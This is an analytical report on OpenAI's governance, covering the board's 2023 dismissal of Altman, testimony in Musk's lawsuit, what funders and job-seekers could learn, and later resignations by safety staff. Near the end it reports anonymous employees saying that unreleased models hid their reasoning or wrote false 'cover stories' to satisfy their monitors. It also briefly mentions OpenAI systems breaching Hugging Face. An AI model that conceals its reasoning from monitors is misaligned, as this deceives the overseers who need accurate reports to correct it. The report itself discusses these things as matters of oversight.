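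The last item concerns a faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). McCauley agreed that Altman's alleged misstatement of the legal department's advice was one of six incidents behind his dismissal. The other five were the ChatGPT launch, the India test, a claim that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, slowness in adding a safety expert to the board, and Altman's alleged claim that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board.

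McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether to believe what Altman told them, The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman defended his honesty on the stand, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026).

None of these witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* reports that OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly pointed out differences between her answers in court and in her deposition. She also sent Altman a kind message just after his dismissal. But the three agree about ChatGPT, and Toner and McCauley had no obvious stake in Musk's winning, so the evidence that the board learned of the launch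 late is strong. The evidence that Altman deliberately lied about GPT-4 Turbo is weaker, because much of it originated with Murati.

Every incident on McCauley's list happened after these employees had left, so they could not have reported those incidents. They could have told the directors that in 2019 Altman had allegedly denied that a contract term existed, and that he had agreed to a private pact about his own removal. If the board had known this in 2021, it might have checked his later assurances sooner.

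### How the board dismissed Altman and lost

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. After more conversations, one or more of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

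Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo with Sutskever and repeatedly asked whether he had checked what Murati told him. He had written that the startup investor Y Combinator had once pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. He also had not asked Jason Kwon, whose legal advice Altman had allegedly misreported. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through safety review. When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

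Sutskever told her he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

Under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other", Sutskever's memo described a conflict between Daniela Amodei and Murati, which he knew about from Murati, and another between Dario Amodei on one side and Brockman and himself on the other. He blamed Altman for neither accepting nor refusing Dario's conditions. The outside directors received this account three years after the Amodeis resigned, and it came from people who had been on the other side of the quarrel, although both Amodeis were well informed and nearby.

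On 16 November 2023 D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The board told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Its members were reluctant to say more even inside the company. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the members explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

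The board now needed Murati to tell the staff what she had told the directors, but she would not. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that hers was the first of more than 750 signatures on a letter from employees threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Toner testified that Murati had waited to see how the wind would blow, without realising "that she was the wind". Murati says that her complaints were entirely about management, and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she told the court Altman had created chaos and at times deceived her, but that she had wanted him to remain chief executive.

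*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares. Sutskever changed sides within days. He testified that he had come to think OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. Altman returned that week, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

Their successors were supposed to learn what had happened from a law firm's investigation, but OpenAI never published a report. Altman told *The New Yorker* he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

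### Would an earlier account have changed the board's conduct?

Suppose that in January 2021 Amodei or Christiano had sent each outside director a dated account of the veto, Altman's alleged denial and the private pact.

It would have arrived nearly two years before ChatGPT and changed how the directors interpreted later events. On its own, the failure to tell them about the launch could have been an oversight by people in a hurry. A director might think there is a 20 percent chance that the chief executive habitually misleads people, and consider each incident twice as likely if he does. Not being told about the ChatGPT launch would by itself raise her estimate to 33 percent. If she also knew of two earlier incidents, her estimate would be 67 percent.

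Those figures assume she takes the leavers' reports at face value. If she thinks former colleagues with a grudge would say much the same about an honest man, and treats each of the two incidents they described as only 1.25 times as likely to be reported if he is dishonest, she ends up at 44 percent. Documents mattered so much because the leavers were not neutral witnesses, whereas she could look up a clause in the Microsoft contract herself. She could also ask Brockman and Sutskever about the pact in front of each other.

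Unlike Murati in 2023, the staff who left no longer worked for Altman, so they could have put their names to what they told the board and repeated it to OpenAI's employees. Many of those employees already saw the departures as a rebuke of his approach, according to Daily Sabah. OpenAI was also much smaller at the time of the departures.

The board would still have been very unlikely to dismiss Altman in 2021. If removal took a majority of the directors, it needed five votes out of eight. Altman and Brockman would have voted no, and Sutskever had been on the other side of the quarrel, so all five outside directors would have had to vote to remove him. They included Zilis, who considered Altman a friend, Hoffman, whom Altman credited with helping to secure the first Microsoft deal, and Karnofsky, whose vote OpenAI could have attacked as a favour to his family. If Karnofsky had stood aside,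 the other four would still have had to be unanimous.

Sutskever later made the same kind of calculation. He testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that this was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened only after several directors left in 2023. Even then, the motion passed with four of six votes, the minimum it needed.

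The events of 2023 also suggest that evidence alone would not have been enough, since the directors had 52 pages of it and still lost within a week. But better evidence could have addressed some of the reasons they lost. Their case was second-hand, they had not questioned the people named in it, and they wouldn't explain it to the staff. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. With two years' notice, the directors could have interviewed people one at a time and kept a record.

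The directors could also have done many things short of dismissing anyone. A director can ask to see a contract without a vote. The board could have had the head of safety report to it twice a year, or required executives to notify it before any major release. Altman would have found such a notification rule hard to oppose openly, and it would have covered ChatGPT. Such measures are the most plausible benefit of an earlier account, and a considerable one, though Altman could have followed them as loosely as he allegedly followed other rules.

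After 2021 the Anthropic founders became steadily less useful as witnesses. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and in October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. At his deposition Eddy asked him about the connections from Toner through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky to Daniela Amodei. If Toner had relied openly on the Amodeis' testimony, Altman's supporters would have used those connections against her.

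Christiano might have escaped this problem. Before Altman's dismissal, he was one of several AI safety experts the directors considered for a board seat. Toner testified that Altman stalled, generally proposed people with commercial backgrounds instead, and contributed to a deadlock. Christiano's silence may have helped keep him eligible, since Altman could more easily have refused a public critic. His case is the best example of discretion preserving a private channel to the board, but the directors never managed to appoint him.

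The directors could also have asked the staff who had left for their account at any time, but nothing in the reported testimony suggests that they did so before voting to dismiss Altman. They spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei the weekend after the dismissal, probably on the Saturday. Sutskever, who was on the call, recalled that it was about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under Anthropic's leadership.

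## What funders and job-seekers could not learn

Unlike OpenAI's directors, donors and job applicants had no right to demand to see a contract, so what they learned depended on whom they knew. A funder who was friends with someone who had left could ask privately what had gone wrong. An engineer considering a job offer from OpenAI in 2021 had little to go on beyond the friendly announcement of December 2020.

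### Open Philanthropy's grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, gave OpenAI $30 million. The grant came with a board seat for a few years, which Holden Karnofsky took. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the purpose was to help with OpenAI's governance early in its development.

Few funders can have had better sources inside a company than Open Philanthropy had at OpenAI. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisers and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. By February 2021, Christiano and both Amodeis had resigned from OpenAI.

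The grant also affected how other people saw OpenAI. In 2017 the blogger Hoffman, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the company must have made the deal to get Open Philanthropy's support for its claim to be an AI safety project. This was a guess about motives, and it conflicts with a later forum comment that Sam Altman had offered the seat casually and wouldn't have minded a refusal. Whatever OpenAI wanted, an outsider could reasonably take the grant as a sign that a careful funder trusted the company.

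Open Philanthropy does not appear to have told the public whether the departures changed its mind. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked how it had used its influence on the board. One commenter, who had gone back through messages from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, said he had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but was unsure what could legally be shared. Another participant remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the board seat had led to good changes, which she could not describe because of a non-disclosure agreement. That is hearsay, but if it is right, confidentiality also kept the funder from explaining what its money had achieved.

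Most of the discussion was about whether the grant had sped up AI development. The first commenter thought it hadn't, because without the grant OpenAI would probably have run short of money and created its for-profit company sooner. A sceptic replied that OpenAI might then have had to accept worse terms from investors. Neither argument would have helped someone in 2021 find out whether Open Philanthropy still thought well of OpenAI.

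Karnofsky's duties as a director and his family's link to Anthropic gave him good reasons to be careful. But Open Philanthropy could have said, without revealing anything about OpenAI, whether it would make the same grant again. Someone other than Karnofsky could have written the statement.

### What job-seekers were told

After Anthropic's launch, one forum reader was surprised by what they believed was the departure of nearly all of OpenAI's safety team for the new company. The reader tried to keep up with the field but found the reasoning behind such changes of view "fairly opaque", and asked anyone who understood it to explain. The reader was apparently wrong about how many had left, if the 2022 headcount of OpenAI's main alignment team was right. With so little testimony from those involved, outsiders could judge OpenAI too harshly or too favorably.

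People who wanted to work on AI safety often took advice from 80,000 Hours, which publishes career guides and runs a job board. The board listed jobs at OpenAI throughout the period the table covers.

| When | What 80,000 Hours did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2023 | Listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety | Some jobs let people do good directly or gain useful experience |
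| June 2023 | Published a guide to working at leading AI labs | A careful lab could do great good, though readers should take enormous care before joining one that might do great harm |
| February 2024 | Defended listing jobs at labs, including some outside safety | For some readers, such a job could be the best next step |
| May 2024 | Decided to revise the guide | Events of the past year had made it more concerned |
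| Summer 2024 | Cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, and rewrote its warning to applicants | It had lost confidence that OpenAI would put the gravest risks first |

These reasons do not include the departure of much of OpenAI's safety leadership in 2020–2021. The earlier version of the guide said that top labs had "excellent reputations" and that a job at one would impress other employers. This was true, but OpenAI's reputation was good partly because some former employees weren't saying what they thought of the company.

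*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024) still concluded that "it's complicated" and that the answer depended on the job and the company. Applicants could easily have missed much of the guide's caution. In May 2023, before the guide first came out, a critic told the group's staff that people would look at a job listing without reading the other material on its website, and asked them to put a warning in the listing itself. 80,000 Hours later removed one of the jobs the critic had flagged, because the job seemed more focused on making models capable than the original advertisement had suggested.

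In the summer of 2024 another critic called on the group to stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether. This critic guessed that most of the first wave of departing safety staff had signed non-disparagement agreements, and therefore "we can't take their lack of criticism as much evidence." The critic had also heard from several former employees that OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI. Some had said so publicly and others only in private, so an applicant without the same contacts would have heard only the public criticism.

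The head of the job board replied that 80,000 Hours did not regard a listing as an endorsement. He kept the security jobs because even a reckless company should protect its models from theft. For safety jobs, he relied on each team's description of its work, and he did not expect these descriptions to be straightforward lies. He would reconsider a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year or changed its stated goal to one less concerned with safety.

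The critic pointed to an advertisement for an alignment researcher and estimated a 60 percent chance that the job was really about improving OpenAI's models. Neither of them could check. Someone who had managed OpenAI's safety staff could have told them how much time people with "safety" in their job titles spent on products. That knowledge would have been most useful to 80,000 Hours in 2021 and 2022. By the summer of 2024 it was more than three years old, and OpenAI had reorganised its safety teams.

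80,000 Hours now also advises people who already work at the labs. In *What should you do next?*, it urges them to use their expertise and influence while they still have them. One of its examples is Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop.

### Elon Musk, a donor with a source inside

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. Unlike most donors, he still had a friend there. The Ringer (2026) quotes a message from that year in which Shivon Zilis asked whether he would like her to stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing". She was on the board by the time Amodei and the others resigned. The message does not show what she told Musk about them, but he was much better placed than a stranger to find out.

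Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, four years after his last contribution, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit he had paid for into a business, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He had three years to bring the first claim and two to bring the second, Finet explains in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*. The case therefore depended on when he had learned what OpenAI was doing.

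Musk testified that he realised it only in 2022, when he heard that Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to earlier events. In 2017 Musk had discussed a for-profit company with the other founders and proposed merging OpenAI with Tesla. In 2019 OpenAI created its capped-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2020, when Microsoft got an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model, Musk posted that this seemed to be "the opposite of open". Musk answered that the cap on investors' returns had seemed compatible with a nonprofit, and that Altman had reassured him after the licence deal.

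In May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. The verdict concerned the timing of the suit, as legal scholars explain in the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, so the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

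Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time to sue ran out was a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) infers that the jurors thought Musk had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. If so, he did not need a former employee to explain it. The events OpenAI relied on were public or ones he had taken part in. A donor who sees a charity publicly doing what he thinks it promised not to do can't safely put off suing until an insider confirms it, or because the chief executive keeps reassuring him.

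It is harder to say when a donor should have known about facts that insiders kept private. An ordinary donor in 2021 could not have known that Microsoft's contract reportedly let it block a merger, or that notes of a board vote contradicted the minutes. The Musk jury did not need to consider such facts. If the departing staff had published them in January 2021, donors would have had better evidence, but a three-year limit for suing might also have started then, which would have given them until January 2024.

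Musk is therefore a poor example of a donor whom the leavers' silence harmed. He also had a rival AI company by the time he sued, and enough money to pay for a three-week trial. A donor who gave $1,000 would have had no friend on the board and no realistic way to take OpenAI to court.

### Anthropic's first backers

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime funder of AI safety work, led it. The other investors included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main funder. The Ringer adds that press reports in May 2026 named Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as another early investor.

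Before backing people who have just left a leading lab, investors normally ask why they left. The founders' answers are not public. Some people around the Amodeis heard them describe Altman's behaviour very harshly, and at least one investor very likely heard something similar. Moskovitz had a particular reason to ask, since he had also paid for most of the grant to OpenAI. Hassabis, who ran OpenAI's main rival, may have known more about the quarrel than OpenAI's job applicants did.

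But the founders could have raised the money without criticising anyone. They had built GPT-3 and described the scaling laws behind it, and an investor who believed that larger models would keep improving had enough reason to back them. It is plausible but unproven that some investors acted on a private warning.

### Whether it was enough to inform a few funders

One possible defense of the leavers is that the public didn't need to know, because the few large funders who mattered had their own sources. This is mostly right about small donors. Open Philanthropy and Musk gave $68 million between them, while Microsoft invested $13 billion from 2019 to 2023, about 190 times as much. Caution from another few hundred donors would not have changed what OpenAI could afford.

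But the same figures count against the defence. By the time the safety staff left, OpenAI no longer depended on the funders who knew them best. Even if Open Philanthropy had heard the whole story, it would have had no further payment large enough to bargain with. The new investors had less reason to worry about a quarrel over trust, and early ones did extremely well. The University of Michigan's endowment invested $20 million, a stake The Ringer reports is now worth $2 billion.

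The defence is weakest for people choosing where to work. More than 750 employees signed the letter supporting Altman in November 2023. Even if OpenAI had 200 employees at the end of 2020, at least 550 of the signatories must have joined in the three years after the departures. Some of them had friends inside who could tell them what had happened, but many others probably decided to join based on what they could read.

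Nobody can say how many would have chosen differently, because no published survey has asked them. Even one percent of 550 is five or six people, which could be most of a small safety team.

There are reasons to think the number was low. OpenAI kept growing after its former directors and employees began to criticise it openly, and AP put its value at $852 billion in May 2026. One forum commenter also argued that anyone who learned of OpenAI's vacancies only through 80,000 Hours was unlikely to do important safety work there. On this view, a listing mattered mainly to undecided people who already knew about the job and might take the listing as approval.

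On the other hand, 80,000 Hours narrowed its listings within about a month of the news about OpenAI's exit agreements. Its readers are unusually interested in whether a lab is safe, so a detailed account in 2021 would probably have influenced them more than the average software engineer and changed some of their decisions, though no public count shows how many of them took jobs at OpenAI.

It is also unclear whether the changes would have made OpenAI safer. If the most cautious applicants had stayed away, the company might have hired people who cared less about the risks. 80,000 Hours kept recommending some of the jobs partly because it wanted careful people in them. An honest account from the people who had left would at least have let applicants weigh that argument before accepting an offer.

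## What later resignations revealed and what followed

In the spring of 2024, people leaving OpenAI began to explain publicly why they left. Since then, former employees of several labs, and some current ones, have criticised the labs in posts, essays, court papers and testimony. Most of these statements were about as general as Amodei's interviews. A few made claims that overseers could check, and one disclosure led OpenAI to change its contracts within a week.

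### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. His refusal to sign the exit agreement had much more effect than this general criticism.

He estimated that the vested equity he stood to lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Time valued it at about $2 million, so losing it would have left the family with about $350,000. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, but when he explained this online he wasn't yet sure what he would say, and he was a bit scared of media attention. He also pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality he had promised on joining.

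Other people in AI safety debated whether he should have signed. One asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Another thought that nobody bound by such a clause should lead a safety organisation or hold a policy post, so signing would have limited his future influence. Some offered to raise money for him. Somebody suggested funding a lawsuit instead, because a ruling that OpenAI could not take back vested equity would free every former employee, while compensation would help only him.

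In late May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Under those terms, Kokotajlo kept the equity he had expected to lose.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the non-disparagement clause, within days of Piper's first article, is the best-documented effect of any of these departures. Because Kokotajlo had never promised to keep the agreement secret, he was one of the few people who could openly confirm that it existed. Altman said the company had already been fixing its exit papers for about a month, which would mean the work began around the time Kokotajlo left. Even if that is right, OpenAI did not tell former staff they were free of the clause until a reporter had the documents.

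### What Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo said in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 and publicly promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left on 14 May 2024.

Leike gave no reasons at first. Three days later he posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The complaint about computing power was much easier to check than the general criticism about products, because OpenAI had promised the team a 20 percent share and presumably kept records of who used its machines. A director could have asked for the team's actual share and compared it with the promise.

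Eleven days after Leike's post, OpenAI's board announced a safety and security committee that included Altman, alongside news that the company was training a new model. OpenAI did not credit Leike, so it is unclear whether his post hastened the committee's creation. The company also broke up the team he had led, and he joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

William Saunders's case is some evidence that the exit agreement mattered. In May he would not say what had prompted his resignation post. Within weeks of OpenAI dropping the clause, he signed an open letter about the labs, and in July he told an interviewer that he had come to fear OpenAI was building the Titanic of AI, though his criticism was still general. The press had also become much more interested in OpenAI's former staff by then, so the contract may not have been the only thing holding him back.

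Kokotajlo gave the clearest example of a specific, checkable fact when he told *The New York Times* in June that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without waiting for the joint safety board to review it. Microsoft denied this, then checked again after the article appeared and confirmed it. Microsoft could look up what it had tested, so nobody had to judge whether Kokotajlo was bitter or had misunderstood OpenAI's culture. The board that dismissed Altman had already heard about the test from an employee, but the public and lawmakers had not.

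In August he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. He also described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about those risks. OpenAI did not comment. The board could have checked his figure against personnel records once it had decided who counted as safety staff. It could also have asked for a list of papers the company had held back, which would have been better evidence than a headcount of whether researchers could publish unwelcome findings.

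### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. Seven of the thirteen signed by name, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Jacob Hilton. All four signatories still at OpenAI were anonymous, and the only current employee of any lab to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

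The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements let them take their worries only to the companies that might be ignoring them. Laws protecting whistleblowers did not help much either, because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks were legal. The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

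1. They would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism of risks, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

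OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle two weeks earlier. The fourth went much further, because it would have loosened employees' duty of confidentiality. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until then. A company could fairly reply that a worried employee is a poor judge of whether a process is adequate, and that rivals also read what whistleblowers publish. The second principle is much easier to defend against these objections, since an anonymous message to a director reveals nothing to competitors.

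No lab appears to have publicly accepted all four. The letter also described no particular event, so by itself it is general criticism. Overseers could learn from it that thirteen people thought the channels were inadequate, and that most of those still working at a lab were unwilling to say so under their own names.

### Adler and the former employees' court brief

Steven Adler, who had worked on testing OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities, left in November 2024. In January 2025 he posted that the pace of AI development left him "pretty terrified". He thought no lab had a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, and that competition pushed even a careful lab to hurry. He was criticizing the whole industry, and no change at OpenAI can be traced to his post.

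In April, Adler and eleven other former employees, including Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Gretchen Krueger and Rosie Campbell, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, and they argued that this would violate OpenAI's mission. They said its leaders had pointed to that control to persuade people to join and stay. They also described a staff meeting in late 2020 at which Altman had called the nonprofit's oversight paramount.

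A judge could test that last claim by asking other people at the meeting or looking for a recording. The people who left in 2020–2021 could also have contributed information, because they were resigning at about the time Altman gave this assurance and knew about the veto Microsoft had reportedly obtained over mergers.

In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the legal power to obstruct the original plan, and OpenAI credited its discussions with them and with civic leaders. Some former employees had also written to the two officials. The former employees' views probably strengthened the case for caution, but they probably did not change the result on their own, since the officials had much stronger tools than a brief filed in someone else's lawsuit.

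### Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and left when it dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI. In May 2026 Musk's lawyers called her to testify. She said that people commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined, and that the company gradually became more like a product business. OpenAI closed both of its long-term safety teams. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, about half of her team left rather than take another job at the company.

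These points would help an overseer understand the change, but her most specific evidence was the GPT-4 test in India. She did not think the model had been very dangerous. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports her argument that a company should establish reliable safety procedures before its technology becomes more powerful. That was a sensible reason to care about a test that had done no known harm. But Kokotajlo had made the incident public almost two years earlier, so the board and the public already knew it had happened.

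Cross-examination also revealed why Campbell had signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return. Many outsiders had read the letter as a vote of confidence, but she told the jury she signed because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that OpenAI probably had a better approach to safety than xAI, Musk's own AI company. She accepted that building AGI probably required a lot of money, but Piedmont Exedra reports that she denied that the mission necessarily needed the computing power that commercial products did. She is a more useful witness than someone who only posts on social media, because a hostile lawyer had a chance to test her account and she conceded points where she thought he was right.

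Her testimony did not change the outcome, because the case was decided on the timing of Musk's lawsuit, and the court never ruled on whether the decline of the safety teams had broken a promise to donors.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the first and largest stage of training models, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He thought researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

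Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so the posts may have influenced when he announced the legislation more than his decision to propose it.

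Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had given up this equity and had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This helps his credibility, but unlike Kokotajlo, who had already earned his equity, Coxon would have lost his even if he had left quietly. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he criticised as harshly as Anthropic.

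He drew a lot of attention but gave overseers little to investigate. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried that it would do so under pressure. His criticism was general, and it was also partly reassuring. Because he had a huge audience and no wish to please Anthropic, his saying he had seen no such compromise is better evidence for the company than a polite silence would have been. But he had only four months to notice any problems, and as a researcher who trained models, he may not have sat in on decisions about releasing them.

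Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, gave a more informative reply. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Directors can ask whether a plan exists and what it would have to include, whereas they can't check a personal probability. Hubinger was among those who were free to criticise OpenAI but had not done so prominently by 2024. Two years later he was openly describing the limits of his own employer's work.

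David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon resigned. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and on 3 October he published an essay in *The Atlantic*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI labs to work with the rigour of nuclear plants.

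An overseer can weigh this argument without seeing a secret document. Robinson supported his general criticism with an incident that was already public. That summer, OpenAI's systems had breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In response to his criticism, a board could ask which of the 12 launches had gone ahead before the safety team was satisfied. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures, but did not address whether trial and error is still an acceptable method.

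Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". If so, very few people still at OpenAI in 2026 had witnessed the quarrel of 2020. Directors who wanted a first-hand account would have had to get it mostly from people who had left.

### Employees who spoke anonymously

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). They said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their best models safely.

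The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal was to use the strongest models only internally. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and researchers feared their leaders would choose profit over safety.

These claims were partly general, since Mills did not identify the models or describe the individual tests. They were still more useful to a director than most resignation letters, because a director could ask the head of safety for every test in which a model had concealed its reasoning since the summer. They were also timelier, because these people were describing models whose release the companies could still prevent, while the staff who left in 2020–2021 described OpenAI's conduct years after the decisions.

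Outsiders find anonymous sources harder to judge. They can't ask whether a source ran the tests or only heard about them, or whether twenty people were repeating what the same two colleagues had said. With so many sources, it is unlikely that one person invented the worries, but their accounts can't be counted as twenty-odd separate observations of the same failure.

In their statements to Mills, neither company flatly denied the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. Both are concrete changes, but neither company said its employees' complaints had caused them. OpenAI's chief scientist had already proposed industry-wide limits on AI development.

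### Why more people spoke after 2024

In May 2024 the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, named seven safety researchers who had left the company in the previous six months: Leike, Sutskever, Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov and Ryan Lowe. At least four of them (Leike, Saunders, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner) publicly criticised OpenAI within six months of leaving. None of the ten people listed earlier who left in 2020–2021 appears to have done so.

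If the year of departure had made no difference, the chance that all four critics among these 17 people would come from the 2024 group would be only 1.5 percent. That would be strong evidence of a change if all 17 had decided independently, but nine of the earlier ten went to Anthropic together and may have made a joint decision to stay quiet. In that case, the earlier group made only two independent decisions, and the figure rises to 28 percent. The contrast still deserves attention, but the sample is too small to explain it.

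What people did next fits the pattern better than the year in which they left.

| Person | Next step | First prominent criticism of OpenAI's leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founded Anthropic | More than four years after leaving |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence | Testimony, 17 months after leaving |
| Mira Murati | Founded Thinking Machines Lab | Testimony in Musk's lawsuit |
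| Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic | Three days after leaving |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Started a nonprofit forecasting group | Within weeks |
| William Saunders | Did not start a rival lab | Less than four months after leaving |

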